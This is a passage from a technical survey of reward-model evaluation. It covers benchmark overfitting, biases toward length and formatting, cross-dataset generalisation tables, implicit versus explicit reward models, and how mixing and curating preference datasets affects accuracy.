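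The same process can happen across a whole field. In their 2025 paper on Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. They also tested 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer benchmarks didn't reliably rise.

For example, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 95.0 on RewardBench, while the much smaller Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B scores 85.2. Yet on the six other benchmarks in the paper, the small model averages 68.6 and the large one 67.0. The researchers built the small model themselves and released it later, so they could have chosen its training data with the newer benchmarks in mind.

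RewardBench 2 allows a similar comparison with the first version. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions were less closely correlated among outside models than among the models they had trained themselves. They see this as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that outside developers had fitted their models to the first version. A model fitted this way would score unusually high on the old test but not on the new one, which would weaken the correlation.

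But a lower correlation could have other causes. Malik and colleagues trained all their models with the same software and a few datasets, while the outside models vary much more in type, base model and training data. Published reward models also tend to be fairly good, and correlations are usually weaker within a narrow range of scores. To separate these explanations, someone would have to write new pairs following the original RewardBench recipe and check whether models developed with RewardBench lose more points on the new pairs than models developed without it.

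The large drop in scores from RewardBench to RewardBench 2 isn't proof of overfitting either. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B falls from 93.8 to 75.8, but most items in RewardBench 2 have three wrong answers instead of one. If the model scored the right answer above each wrong one 93.8% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would score the right answer above all three $0.938^3 \approx 82.5\%$ of the time. The change of format alone could explain about 11 of the 18 points, and harder questions could explain some or all of the rest.

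### Length and formatting

RM-Bench can separate the effect of style from the effect of correctness. GPT-4o wrote all the correct chat responses, and people checked both these and the copies with inserted errors. Every response comes in a concise version, a longer version, and a longer version with headings, bold text and lists. Since the content stays the same, any change in a reward model's accuracy between the three versions must come from the style.

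Wang and colleagues trained two reward models on Llama 3.3 70B, one with the English parts of their preference data and one with the part in other languages. They compared how often each preferred the correct response:

| Correct response | Incorrect response | English-trained model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Concise | Longer | 59.8% | 78.3% |
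| Concise | Longer, formatted | 54.9% | 76.7% |
| Longer | Longer | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Longer | Longer, formatted | 75.8% | 79.8% |

The two models are almost equally good when both responses have the same style. When only the incorrect response is longer, the English-trained model loses nearly 25 points and the multilingual one about six. Its preference for length helps the English-trained model when the correct response is longer, and on RM-Bench's easy level it scores 92.1% to the multilingual model's 86.5%. If a benchmark's correct responses were usually longer, it would rank the English-trained model higher for the wrong reason.

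A reward model can score high on RewardBench and still prefer a polished wrong answer to a plainer correct one. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scores 94.3 on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench Liu and colleagues measured its accuracy at 88.9% on easy pairs and 42.1% on hard pairs, where the incorrect answer is the more polished one. Guessing would get about 50%. On the hard pairs, their best new models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and its experimental version, score 86.5% and 93.5%. The version built on Qwen3-8B scores only 70.1%, so neither size nor the shared training data fully explains the improvement.

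But style sometimes matters. For their coding data, Wang and colleagues told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on that data scores 94.0% at RM-Bench's easy level and 52.2% at the hard level. The model may have learned what the annotators were asked to value, while RM-Bench tests something narrower. Even so, it is a poor choice for someone who needs correct answers.

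Verhoeven and colleagues found a similar reliance on surface cues in 2026, using ordinary human preferences rather than inserted errors. Their reward models generally predicted that people would prefer responses that were longer, more complex, and complied with the request. When people instead chose a short answer or a refusal, the models tended to get the pair right only if they had been trained on it. Features like these, together with information about the users and the responses, explained 52% of the variation in how well the models did on unseen pairs in PRISM and 38% in Community.

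An RM-Bench total also depends on how the scores are averaged, even when the model's choices stay the same. Wang and colleagues average the four subjects, while Liu and colleagues average the three levels. Each level pools all the prompts, which gives more weight to safety, the subject on which most models do best. For Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, the two papers report nearly the same accuracy at every level, but their totals are 70.7 and 72.2, respectively.

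### Tests with rewritten text

Another way to find surface cues is to reword a prompt or its responses without changing the meaning. The correct label stays the same, so a good reward model should make the same choice. If accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, the rewording must have changed the model's choice on at least 10% of the pairs. The true share could be higher, because some choices may have changed from wrong to right, offsetting some that changed from right to wrong.

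reWordBench (2025) is a benchmark of this kind, which tests reward models on transformed inputs, including text with typing errors. The experiments by Razin and colleagues described earlier used the same idea and found that paraphrasing and translation hurt implicit reward models more than scalar ones. A robust model can still fail such a test if the rewriting accidentally changes the meaning, so someone has to check the new text.

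### Defences and their costs

The simplest protection against contamination is to use prompts that nobody has seen. Malik and colleagues did this for about 70% of RewardBench 2, which required much manual checking, and they discarded more than a third of their initial prompts. The protection weakens over time because anyone can now download the benchmark and train on it.

New prompts can still resemble the training data. RewardBench 2 takes its unseen prompts from unreleased WildChat conversations, while Wang and colleagues took their general and science prompts from the public part of WildChat. A model trained on one set could have an advantage on the other even if they share no prompts, because both come from users of the same service.

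Overlap checks are easy to run, but the word-matching script can miss paraphrases and flag harmless common phrases. It also needs access to the training data. Even developers who publish their preference data usually start from a language model whose earlier training data is secret, and the Magpie case suggests that test prompts can enter through that earlier data. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty tests of language models, which prevents overlap with those tests but doesn't rule out overlap with reward model training sets.

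Benchmark builders can take all the responses to a prompt from one language model, as RM-Bench's chat section does, so that recognising the author doesn't help a reward model. Verhoeven and colleagues go further and recommend testing reward models on groups of users or language models that were absent from the training data. This requires records of who wrote and labelled each response, which many preference datasets lack.

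A private test set prevents developers from training on the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the set for faults. Wang and colleagues could point out the boxed answers in RewardBench only because the pairs were public. Developers also have to hand over their models or trust the organisers to send them prompts without the labels. If they can submit without limit, they can still fit their models to the private set by keeping the version that scores best.

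## How does a model trained on one dataset do on the others?

Researchers can measure how well reward models generalise by training one on each of several preference datasets and testing every model on all the datasets. The results form a table of accuracies, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, published a table of this kind. They trained models on UltraFeedback, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH), and on votes from Chatbot Arena. They tested each model on held-out pairs from all three and on three further datasets. These are the accuracies of their scalar models built on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google:

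| Trained on | UltraFeedback | HH | Arena | WebGPT | Summaries | Nectar | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7 | 58.0 | 74.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 69.7 | 67.4 |
| HH | 63.9 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 59.5 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 64.2 |
| Arena | 66.2 | 54.2 | 74.1 | 59.1 | 58.7 | 67.8 | 63.4 |

The diagonal (77.7, 70.4 and 74.1) contains the in-distribution accuracies, and the rest are out-of-distribution. Comparing numbers down a column is safer than comparing them along a row, because the models in a column are tested on the same pairs. Annotators disagree a lot about summaries, so part of the UltraFeedback model's drop from 77.7% on its own dataset to 62.5% on summaries is unrelated to generalisation.

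The row average mixes the two kinds of result. If $a_{ij}$ is the accuracy of the model trained on dataset $i$ and tested on dataset $j$, and there are $D$ test sets, then

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{D}\,a_{ii} + \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij}$$

A model can raise its row average by learning its own dataset better or by doing better on the others, and the average doesn't show which. In the table, the HH model's average is 0.9 points higher than the Arena model's, but on the four test sets that are new to both, the Arena model averages 63.0 and the HH model 61.9. The HH model is ahead overall because training on HH adds about 16 points on the HH test, while training on Arena adds only about 7 on the Arena test. Differences of one point are too small to establish which model generalises better, but even if they were reliable, the row average would favour the wrong model.

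One way to measure transfer is to ask how much of the home model's advantage over guessing another model achieves on the same test:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} - 0.5}{a_{jj} - 0.5}$$

| Trained on | UltraFeedback test | HH test | Arena test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 100% | 39% | 101% |
| HH | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| Arena | 59% | 20% | 100% |

A model trained on UltraFeedback does as well on the Arena test as one trained on Arena itself, even though GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and website visitors labelled Arena. Transfer is also far from symmetrical. The HH model keeps 72% of the advantage on Arena, but the Arena model keeps only 20% on HH, so describing two datasets simply as similar or different would be misleading.

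UltraFeedback has about 340,000 pairs and Arena has 22,000, so some of the difference between rows could be due to the amount of data. Some of Nectar's prompts come from HH and UltraFeedback, so it is only partly out-of-distribution for models trained on either dataset.

### An early table with five datasets

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, controlled for dataset size. They trained a separate reward model on each of five datasets: Summarize (OpenAI's summarisation data), WebGPT, Helpful, Harmless and OASST1 (conversations from the OpenAssistant project). WebGPT was the smallest, with 17,106 training pairs, so they sampled that many from each of the others. All five models started from Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with 1.4 billion parameters.

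Their revised version from 2024, which used 40,000 training pairs per dataset and repeated pairs where necessary, gives these accuracies for the diagonal and for the starting model:

| Dataset | Starting model | Model trained on this dataset | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 52.4 | 67.8 | 15.4 |
| Harmless | 50.7 | 69.1 | 18.4 |
| OASST1 | 51.3 | 62.4 | 11.2 |
| WebGPT | 48.5 | 65.7 | 17.2 |
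| Summarize | 51.1 | 62.6 | 11.5 |

The starting model scores close to 50% on every test because its output layer is still untrained, so its rewards are almost arbitrary. The diagonal averages 65.5%, but its five accuracies come from five different models, none of which would average that much over all five tests.

In Zeng and colleagues' 2023 table, the models trained on Helpful, OASST1, WebGPT and Summarize mostly do better than the starting model on one another's tests. Apart from a 0.8-point drop for the WebGPT model on Summarize, which is well within sampling error, every loss occurs either when the Harmless model is tested on another dataset or when another model is tested on Harmless. These results are less general than the paper's conclusion that training on one dataset damages a model's original performance on the others.

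The exact size of these losses is uncertain. The revision gives LLaMa2-7B, a larger model from Meta, the same accuracies that the 2023 version gave the Pythia-1.4B starting model. The baseline on the Harmless test could be either 47.2% or 50.7%, so a loss could be 3.5 points larger or smaller depending on which is right. The pattern is easier to trust than the numbers, particularly because the reward distributions are consistent with it. On the Harmless test pairs, training on Harmless moved the gap between chosen and rejected rewards in one direction, and training on any of the other four datasets moved it in the opposite direction.

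### Unfamiliar inputs and conflicting preferences

A reward model can do badly on a new dataset because the prompts and responses are unlike any it has seen, or because the labels reflect different preferences. The Helpful and Harmless datasets are the standard example of the second problem. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) collected both kinds of preference to train a single assistant, but the two can favour opposite responses. If someone asks which cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed, an annotator judging helpfulness would probably choose the full answer, while one judging harmlessness might choose a refusal.

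More varied text should help a model with unfamiliar inputs, but it can't help with a real conflict, because a single reward can't rank the full answer both above and below the refusal.

A single accuracy doesn't reveal which problem is present. Suppose that a reward model predicts the preferences of its own training set correctly on a share $a$ of the new pairs, and that the new dataset's labels contradict those preferences on a share $s$. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the contradictions, its measured accuracy is

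$$a(1-s) + (1-a)s = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - s\right)$$

With $a = 0.55$ and $s = 0$, the model generalizes poorly to the new text, but the two datasets agree completely. With $a = 0.75$ and $s = 0.4$, it generalizes fairly well, but the datasets often disagree. The accuracy is 55% in both cases.

Zeng and colleagues call a pair an agreed sample if all the separately trained models score the chosen response higher, and a disagreed sample if only some do. But models can disagree because of their own mistakes as well as conflicting preferences. Five models that are each right 60% of the time, with independent mistakes, would all be right on only $0.6^5 \approx 8\%$ of pairs and would disagree on 91%, even if nobody's preferences conflicted.

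Accuracy well below 50% is better evidence of conflict, since the formula gives it only when $s$ is above one half (or the model predicts the preferences in its own training dataset worse than chance). Lin and colleagues also ran their Gemma-2B models on RewardBench, where the scalar model trained on Arena scored 37.7% on Safety. The chosen response is a refusal in about two thirds of the Safety pairs, so a model that always preferred answering over refusing would score 34%. The model trained on HH, half of which is about harmlessness, scored 74.1%. Arena's visitors plausibly prefer an answer in many cases where RewardBench labels the refusal as better.

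Even this evidence can mislead. The same Arena model scored 35.9% on Chat Hard, where many of the rejected responses answer the wrong question. Arena voters presumably don't want such answers, so the model more likely learned a shortcut, such as a preference for polish, that usually works on Arena but usually fails on Chat Hard.

Researchers can separate the effect of unfamiliar text from the effect of different preferences by changing only one at a time. To measure the effect of unfamiliar text, they keep the labellers and instructions the same and change the text. Lin and colleagues did this by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which the same labellers had judged. They also kept UltraFeedback's prompts but generated new responses with two versions of Llama 3 8B, and had GPT-4 label them using UltraFeedback's procedure. A fall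 in accuracy in either experiment would be hard to attribute to different preferences, although the new pairs could also be harder to judge.

Researchers could measure conflict by having annotators label the same pairs twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The share of labels that flip, minus the share that flips when people repeat the same task, would estimate $s$ directly. Training a separate model on each set of labels would then show how much of the conflict the models learn. Neither cross-dataset table includes this control, so the losses around Harmless are good evidence of conflict but don't measure how large it is.

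### Which properties of a dataset matter?

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) examined what makes one preference dataset more useful than another. They compared HH, UltraFeedback, Arena votes and SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, using base models with 350 million to seven billion parameters. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs from each dataset and on RewardBench.

Training on more data improved accuracy on the held-out pairs. The largest gains came from SafeRLHF, where each doubling of the training set raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7% on average, depending on the base model. Larger base models gained less from each doubling than smaller ones. But on RewardBench, more data often didn't improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

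In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the subject of the data mattered more than its size. At every training size, UltraFeedback gave the best results on Chat, HH on Reasoning and SafeRLHF on Safety. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH. Shen and colleagues don't name the category, but it was presumably Safety. This reduces the worry about the difference in size between UltraFeedback and Arena in Lin and colleagues' table, but doesn't remove it. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a preference dataset report how much better a model does when trained on the whole set than on a random 10 to 25% of it.

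They also tested the effect of wrong labels by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. They report that accuracy hardly changed until they had swapped 30 to 40%. There is a simple reason why reward models might tolerate this. If a share $q$ of people prefer response A, and a share $p$ of the labels are swapped at random, the share of labels that favour A becomes $q'$, where

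$$q' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2p)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $p$ is below one half, most labels favour the same response as before. For example, with $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.3$, 66% of the labels favour A. The reward model should then become less confident but keep the same ranking. Shen and colleagues found that its predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they added noise.

The tolerance for label noise is smaller than their summary suggests, because they express the results as a percentage of the accuracy without noise. With 30% of labels swapped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of that accuracy. If a model started at 70% accuracy, keeping 93% of it would mean falling to 65% and losing a quarter of its advantage over guessing, which is right 50% of the time. Keeping 78.9%, as Llama2-7B did on HH, would mean falling to 55% and losing three quarters of that advantage.

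The researchers also measured how similar the two responses in each pair are by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. HH has many more pairs with near-identical responses than UltraFeedback. Training only on pairs with clearly different responses often helped the smallest model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

HH's predictions also moved towards 50% faster than those of most other datasets when the researchers added noise, which they take as a sign that its labels were already noisier. Noisy labels and similar responses could both make HH a hard test for models trained on other datasets, and may explain some of the poor transfer to HH that would otherwise look like conflict between the datasets.

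None of these properties predicts both kinds of accuracy. Size is a reasonable guide to in-distribution accuracy. For predicting accuracy on a benchmark, it is more useful to know whether the training data covers the same subject and rewards the same behaviour as the benchmark.

### Implicit and explicit reward models on new data

The kind of reward model also affects how well it transfers. Lin and colleagues compared implicit reward models with explicit ones (the scalar models described earlier) in five settings. In three of them, they trained on one dataset and tested on five others. The other two were the controlled experiments with new prompts and new responses. On the shifted data, the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower than the explicit models' on average, and 7% lower at most.

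These figures are differences between two kinds of model on the same test, and not the whole cost of moving to new data, which is much larger. Lin and colleagues give results for nine combinations of language model and training set in the three mixed settings. Averaged over all nine, the accuracies are:

| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 76.6 | 66.3 | 10.4 |
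| Implicit | 76.7 | 63.5 | 13.2 |

Explicit models won 52% of the comparisons on in-distribution tests but 95% of those on other datasets. A developer who ran only in-distribution tests would therefore have no reason to prefer either kind.

Razin and colleagues reject one possible explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder job because the same network has to generate good responses as well as recognise them. They prove that an implicit model can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one even if training multiplies the probability of generating a correct response by no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 2.7, so a language model that produced a correct answer once in a million attempts could learn to score every correct answer above every incorrect one while still answering correctly less than three times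 in a million. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment described earlier confirmed that this can happen in practice.

Their own explanation, mentioned earlier, is that implicit models depend more on the exact words, or more precisely on tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. To show why, they work out how one training step on a pair $(x, y_c, y_r)$ changes the reward for some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. If only the output layer changes, the result for an explicit model is

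$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x, \bar y},\; h_{x, y_c} - h_{x, y_r} \big\rangle$$

Here $h$ is the vector the network uses to represent a prompt and response, $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is a positive number. The angle brackets measure how closely two of these vectors point in the same direction. The reward for $\bar y$ rises if its representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Representations largely reflect meaning, so the reward for a paraphrase of a good response should also rise.

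For an implicit model, the corresponding formula compares the responses token by token, and the coefficient of each term depends on whether the tokens are identical. If they differ, the coefficient can be negative, especially when each token is a likely alternative to the other. Training can then lower the reward of a response that means the same as the chosen one.

The simplest case is a response of one token. Let $u_a$ be the output layer's vector for token $a$ and $u_a^0$ its value before training. Under the same assumption as before, the difference between the implicit rewards of tokens $a$ and $b$ is

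$$r(x,a) - r(x,b) = \beta\, \big\langle (u_a - u_b) - (u_a^0 - u_b^0),\; h_x \big\rangle$$

Training on a pair changes only the vectors of its two tokens. If neither $a$ nor $b$ occurred as a response in training, their vectors haven't changed, so their rewards are equal. An implicit model that learned to prefer "yes" to "no" would give equal rewards to "yeah" and "nope", and its accuracy on such new responses would be exactly 50%. An explicit model could get them right if the network represents "yeah" and "yes" similarly.

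With longer responses, implicit reward models can do worse than chance. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed, using four hand-written responses of each type. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Agreement was still the better response in the paraphrased set, so near-zero accuracy doesn't always mean that two datasets reward opposite things.

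This experiment is artificially simple, and explicit models also lose accuracy on paraphrases of real data. Razin and colleagues ran a stronger check by repeating the UltraFeedback experiment described earlier with the subjects reversed. They trained on maths, then used another maths test as the change in wording and chat and code as the new subjects. Implicit models again did worse than explicit ones when the wording changed, and about as well or better when the subject changed.

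Lin and colleagues' RewardBench results only partly fit this. On Reasoning, which contains code and maths, the implicit model trained on Arena scored 73.6% and the explicit one 62.0%. But the explicit model won by about 5 points when the training data was HH, and by about 11 when it was UltraFeedback. These results come from a single small language model, but they are a reason to doubt that implicit models will always stay accurate when the subject changes.

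### Tests with more than one preference

The datasets in a cross-dataset table differ in many ways at once. *RMGAP*, the test of diverse preferences mentioned earlier, comes closer to changing only the preference. Its 1,097 items cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and each has four responses to the same basic request. Language models wrote each response to fit a different style profile, which sets one of five levels for each of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. The four profiles for an item are at least eight levels apart in total.

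A language model then took all four responses as input and wrote a prompt for each, meant to make that response the best of the four. In a published example about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal response is paired with a prompt for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a prompt for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which makes 12 prompts per item.

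This design prevents a reward model from scoring well by applying one standard of quality to every prompt. Suppose a model ranks the four responses in the same order for every prompt. Its top-ranked response is correct for one prompt in four, so its best-of-4 accuracy is 25%. In any pair of responses, each is the right choice under its own prompt, so its pairwise accuracy is 50%. Both figures equal chance, even if most people would agree with the model's ranking.

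The best of the 24 reward models reached 69.97% pairwise and 49.27% best-of-4 accuracy, according to the paper's introduction. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B has the top pairwise score, but its best-of-4 accuracy in the results table is 49.16%. If its mistakes were independent, its best-of-4 accuracy would be only $0.6997^3 \approx 34\%$, so the mistakes must cluster on certain prompts.

| Reward model | Pairwise | Best-of-4 |
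|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0 | 46.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM (explicit) | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO (implicit) | 55.4 | 31.1 |

The two Tulu models share a base model, and the explicit one scores about seven points higher in pairwise accuracy. That agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding, although the models may differ in more than the type of reward.

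RewardBench 2 scores would not predict these results well. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores about six points more than the Qwen version there but comes second here. The same reversal occurred on the Chinese legal benchmark, possibly because of Qwen's stronger grounding in Chinese, but that can't be the reason here because the researchers removed non-English prompts. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B is about ten points behind the Llama version of Skywork on RewardBench 2 but only 0.7 points behind it here.

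The scalar and implicit models did worst on reasoning. The researchers had checked the answers to maths and coding problems, so all four responses should be correct, and a reward model that mainly rewards correctness has little basis for choosing between them. Generative models did worst on writing. Their scores also varied greatly with the scoring method. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 66.8% of pairs right with one method but 43.8% when it rated each response separately. The low score is probably due to ties, which are common with separate ratings and which the metric counts as mistakes, rather than to a preference for the wrong style.

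Another measure, ranking consistency, is the share of cases in which a model ranks the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt. Random rankings would match once in 576 cases on average. But a model that ignored the prompt would always produce matching rankings, so consistency is informative only alongside accuracy. The researchers report that scalar models combined consistency and accuracy better than generative models did.

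Flaws in the test may account for some of the 30-point shortfall in pairwise accuracy. Language models wrote the prompts and did most of the checking, and people inspected a random 20% of the items, so some prompts may not determine which response is better. The test also states the preference in the prompt, whereas real users often don't explain what they want. A reward model that correctly interprets a stated preference may still be unable to infer an unstated one.

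When the prompt doesn't reveal whose preference applies, conflicting labels limit a reward model's average accuracy. Suppose two groups label the same pairs and disagree on a share $s$ of them. A reward model that gives each response one score can agree with only one group on each disputed pair, so its average accuracy over the two sets of labels can't exceed $1 - s/2$, which is 85% when $s = 0.3$. A model that always agrees with the first group on the disputed pairs, and is right on the rest, scores 100% and 70%, while one that agrees with each group on half of them scores 85% on both. Their averages are the same, although the first model would serve one group perfectly and the other badly. Training on both sets of labels can change which group the model agrees with on each disputed pair, but it can't raise the limit.

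## Does training on a mixture of datasets generalise better?

Training on several preference datasets exposes a reward model to a wider range of prompts and responses than training on one, so the model may do better than a single-source model on a dataset that is new to both. It will usually also do better on the datasets in its own mixture because they are in-distribution, so only the gain on new datasets is evidence of better generalisation.

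### UltraRM

In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained three versions of UltraRM, an early mixed-data reward model, all starting from LLaMA2-13B. One version used only the 340,025 pairs in UltraFeedback. The other two added 198,556 pairs from SHP, 118,263 from Anthropic's Helpful data and 92,858 from OpenAI's summarisation data, for a total of 749,702.

These datasets don't all record the strength of a preference, so the researchers used a modified loss:

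$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is the difference between the two responses' ratings, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is 0 for datasets that only record which response is better. If the better response's reward is 0.8 higher, the loss is 0.37 with no margin but 0.69 with a margin of 0.8, so training pushes the rewards of clearly different responses further apart.

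The versions also differ in how they use UltraFeedback. GPT-4 had rated every response for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and had separately given it an overall rating. These are the accuracies on four human-labelled test sets, with Ziya, the best earlier open model that has all four results, for comparison:

| Training data | Helpful | Summaries | SHP | WebGPT | Average |
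|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziya (earlier model) | 61.4 | 60.3 | 57.0 | 61.8 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback only, mean of four ratings | 66.7 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| Mixture, mean of four ratings | 71.0 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Mixture, overall rating | 71.0 | 73.0 | 73.6 | 62.0 | 69.9 |

Cui and colleagues report that the version trained only on UltraFeedback beat the open baselines by over 6.3 points on average (the table gives 6.7). Better data may not be the only reason, because Ziya is built on a model about half the size.

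Adding the three human-labelled datasets raised the average by another 4.2 points with the mean of four ratings, or 3.1 with the overall ratings. With the mean of four ratings, the gains were 4.3 points on Helpful, 7.2 on the summaries and 5.3 on SHP, which all have training data in the mixture, and 0.1 on WebGPT, which doesn't. So about 99% of that improvement was in-distribution.

The model trained on the mixture with overall ratings has a higher average than the one trained on UltraFeedback alone, but it scored 3.1 points lower on WebGPT. The ratings may explain this loss more than the mixing does. As the researchers point out, GPT-4 saw all four responses to a prompt together when it gave the separate ratings, but only one at a time when it gave the overall rating, which probably made the overall ratings less consistent.

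Cui and colleagues take the WebGPT result as evidence that UltraFeedback transfers well. It is also evidence that adding pairs from three other sources, which more than doubled the training data, did not improve accuracy on a fourth. UltraFeedback may already have been varied enough. Its prompts come from six datasets and its responses from 17 language models, so the version trained on it alone is single-source only in that one judge labelled everything. A ceiling on WebGPT accuracy is unlikely to be the reason, since models trained partly on WebGPT have reached 72% on its held-out pairs.

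### How familiar test sets raise an average

Suppose that $k$ of a benchmark's $D$ datasets have training data in the mixture. If the mixture gains $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ points on average on those datasets and $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ on the others, the benchmark average rises by

$$\Delta = \frac{k}{D}\,\Delta_{\text{in}} + \frac{D-k}{D}\,\Delta_{\text{out}}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the mixture includes training data for the first three datasets:

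| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 (new) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-source model | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 | 63 |
| Mixed-data model | 68 | 70 | 72 | 66 | 69 |
| Gain | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

The mixed-data model gains 6 points on average but does not improve on new data. If the benchmark had contained one dataset from the training mixture and three new ones, the same improvement on familiar data would have raised the average by only 2 points. The average gain therefore depends partly on how many of the test sets the developers also trained on.

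### Tulu and Skywork data on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues ran a better test of generalisation, because RewardBench 2 has no training portion and most of its prompts were unseen. They trained reward models on the Tulu preference mixture, on the Skywork preference mixture, and on both. The Tulu data consists of about 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o labelled, with responses from many language models. The Skywork data has about 80,000 pairs selected from existing preference datasets. Five base models have results for all three options:

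| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both | Gain over the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 1.5 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 2.7 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 8.8 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 2.3 |

Training on both datasets together beats training on either alone for all five base models in the table, though most of the gains are within two standard errors of zero if the scores are treated as independent. The agreement across models is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because all the models were evaluated on the same test and the first three base models are successive stages of one model's training.

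Averaging each domain over the five base models shows where the gain comes from:

| Domain | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 72.8 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| Precise instruction following | 36.1 | 37.1 | 41.3 |
| Maths | 63.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Safety | 81.9 | 88.7 | 86.3 |
| Focus | 73.7 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| Ties | 57.6 | 59.9 | 70.3 |
| Average | 64.2 | 66.6 | 70.3 |

The Tulu data is much better for factuality, and the Skywork data for safety and focus. The combined models keep most of both advantages, but they score lower than the Skywork-only models on focus for all five base models and on safety for four of the five.

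Taking the better of the two single-dataset scores in every domain would give an average of 68.4. The models trained on both datasets average 70.3, so mixing the data does more than combine each dataset's strengths. The additional 1.9 points come mainly from ties and precise instruction following, the two domains with the fewest prompts, and are strongly influenced by Qwen. Its ties score rises from 56.0 with Skywork data alone to 87.6 with both datasets, which accounts for 5.3 points of its 8.8-point gain in average score.

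Malik and colleagues did not control for the amount of data. The combined set has over four times as many pairs as Skywork and about 30% more than Tulu. They mention that using only part of the two datasets made the results worse, so some of the gain could come from having more pairs rather than more varied ones. But quantity can't explain all of it, because training on the 80,000 Skywork pairs gave better results than training on the 270,000 Tulu pairs for all five base models.

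Each score is also the best of an unstated number of runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the best of ten runs will be about 0.8 points higher on average than the best of two. A difference in the number of runs could therefore explain about half of the 1.5-point gain for Tulu 8B SFT, but not the larger gains.

A new test set may contain the same kinds of pairs as an older one. The design of Focus is partly based on Chat Hard, so the OffsetBias pairs in the Skywork data, which seemed to help on Chat Hard, may also help on Focus.

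### Curation and quantity

Combining every public preference dataset would be a good strategy if variety and quantity were enough. Liu and colleagues came close to testing this strategy when they built Skywork-Reward-V2. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 sources and developed a procedure for deciding which ones to keep.

In the first stage, people checked the labels of a small set of pairs, using search engines and language models but making the final decision themselves. Language models labelled a larger set, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the larger set and tested it on the human-checked one. Then they looked for more pairs like the ones it had trouble with. If the reward model gave the correct choice a probability $p$, the number of similar pairs they retrieved was

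$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. A mistake led to eight new pairs and a correct choice with $p = 0.7$ to three. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs.

The second stage was automatic. The researchers trained another reward model only on the human-checked labels. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the language model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. The final training set has 26 million pairs.

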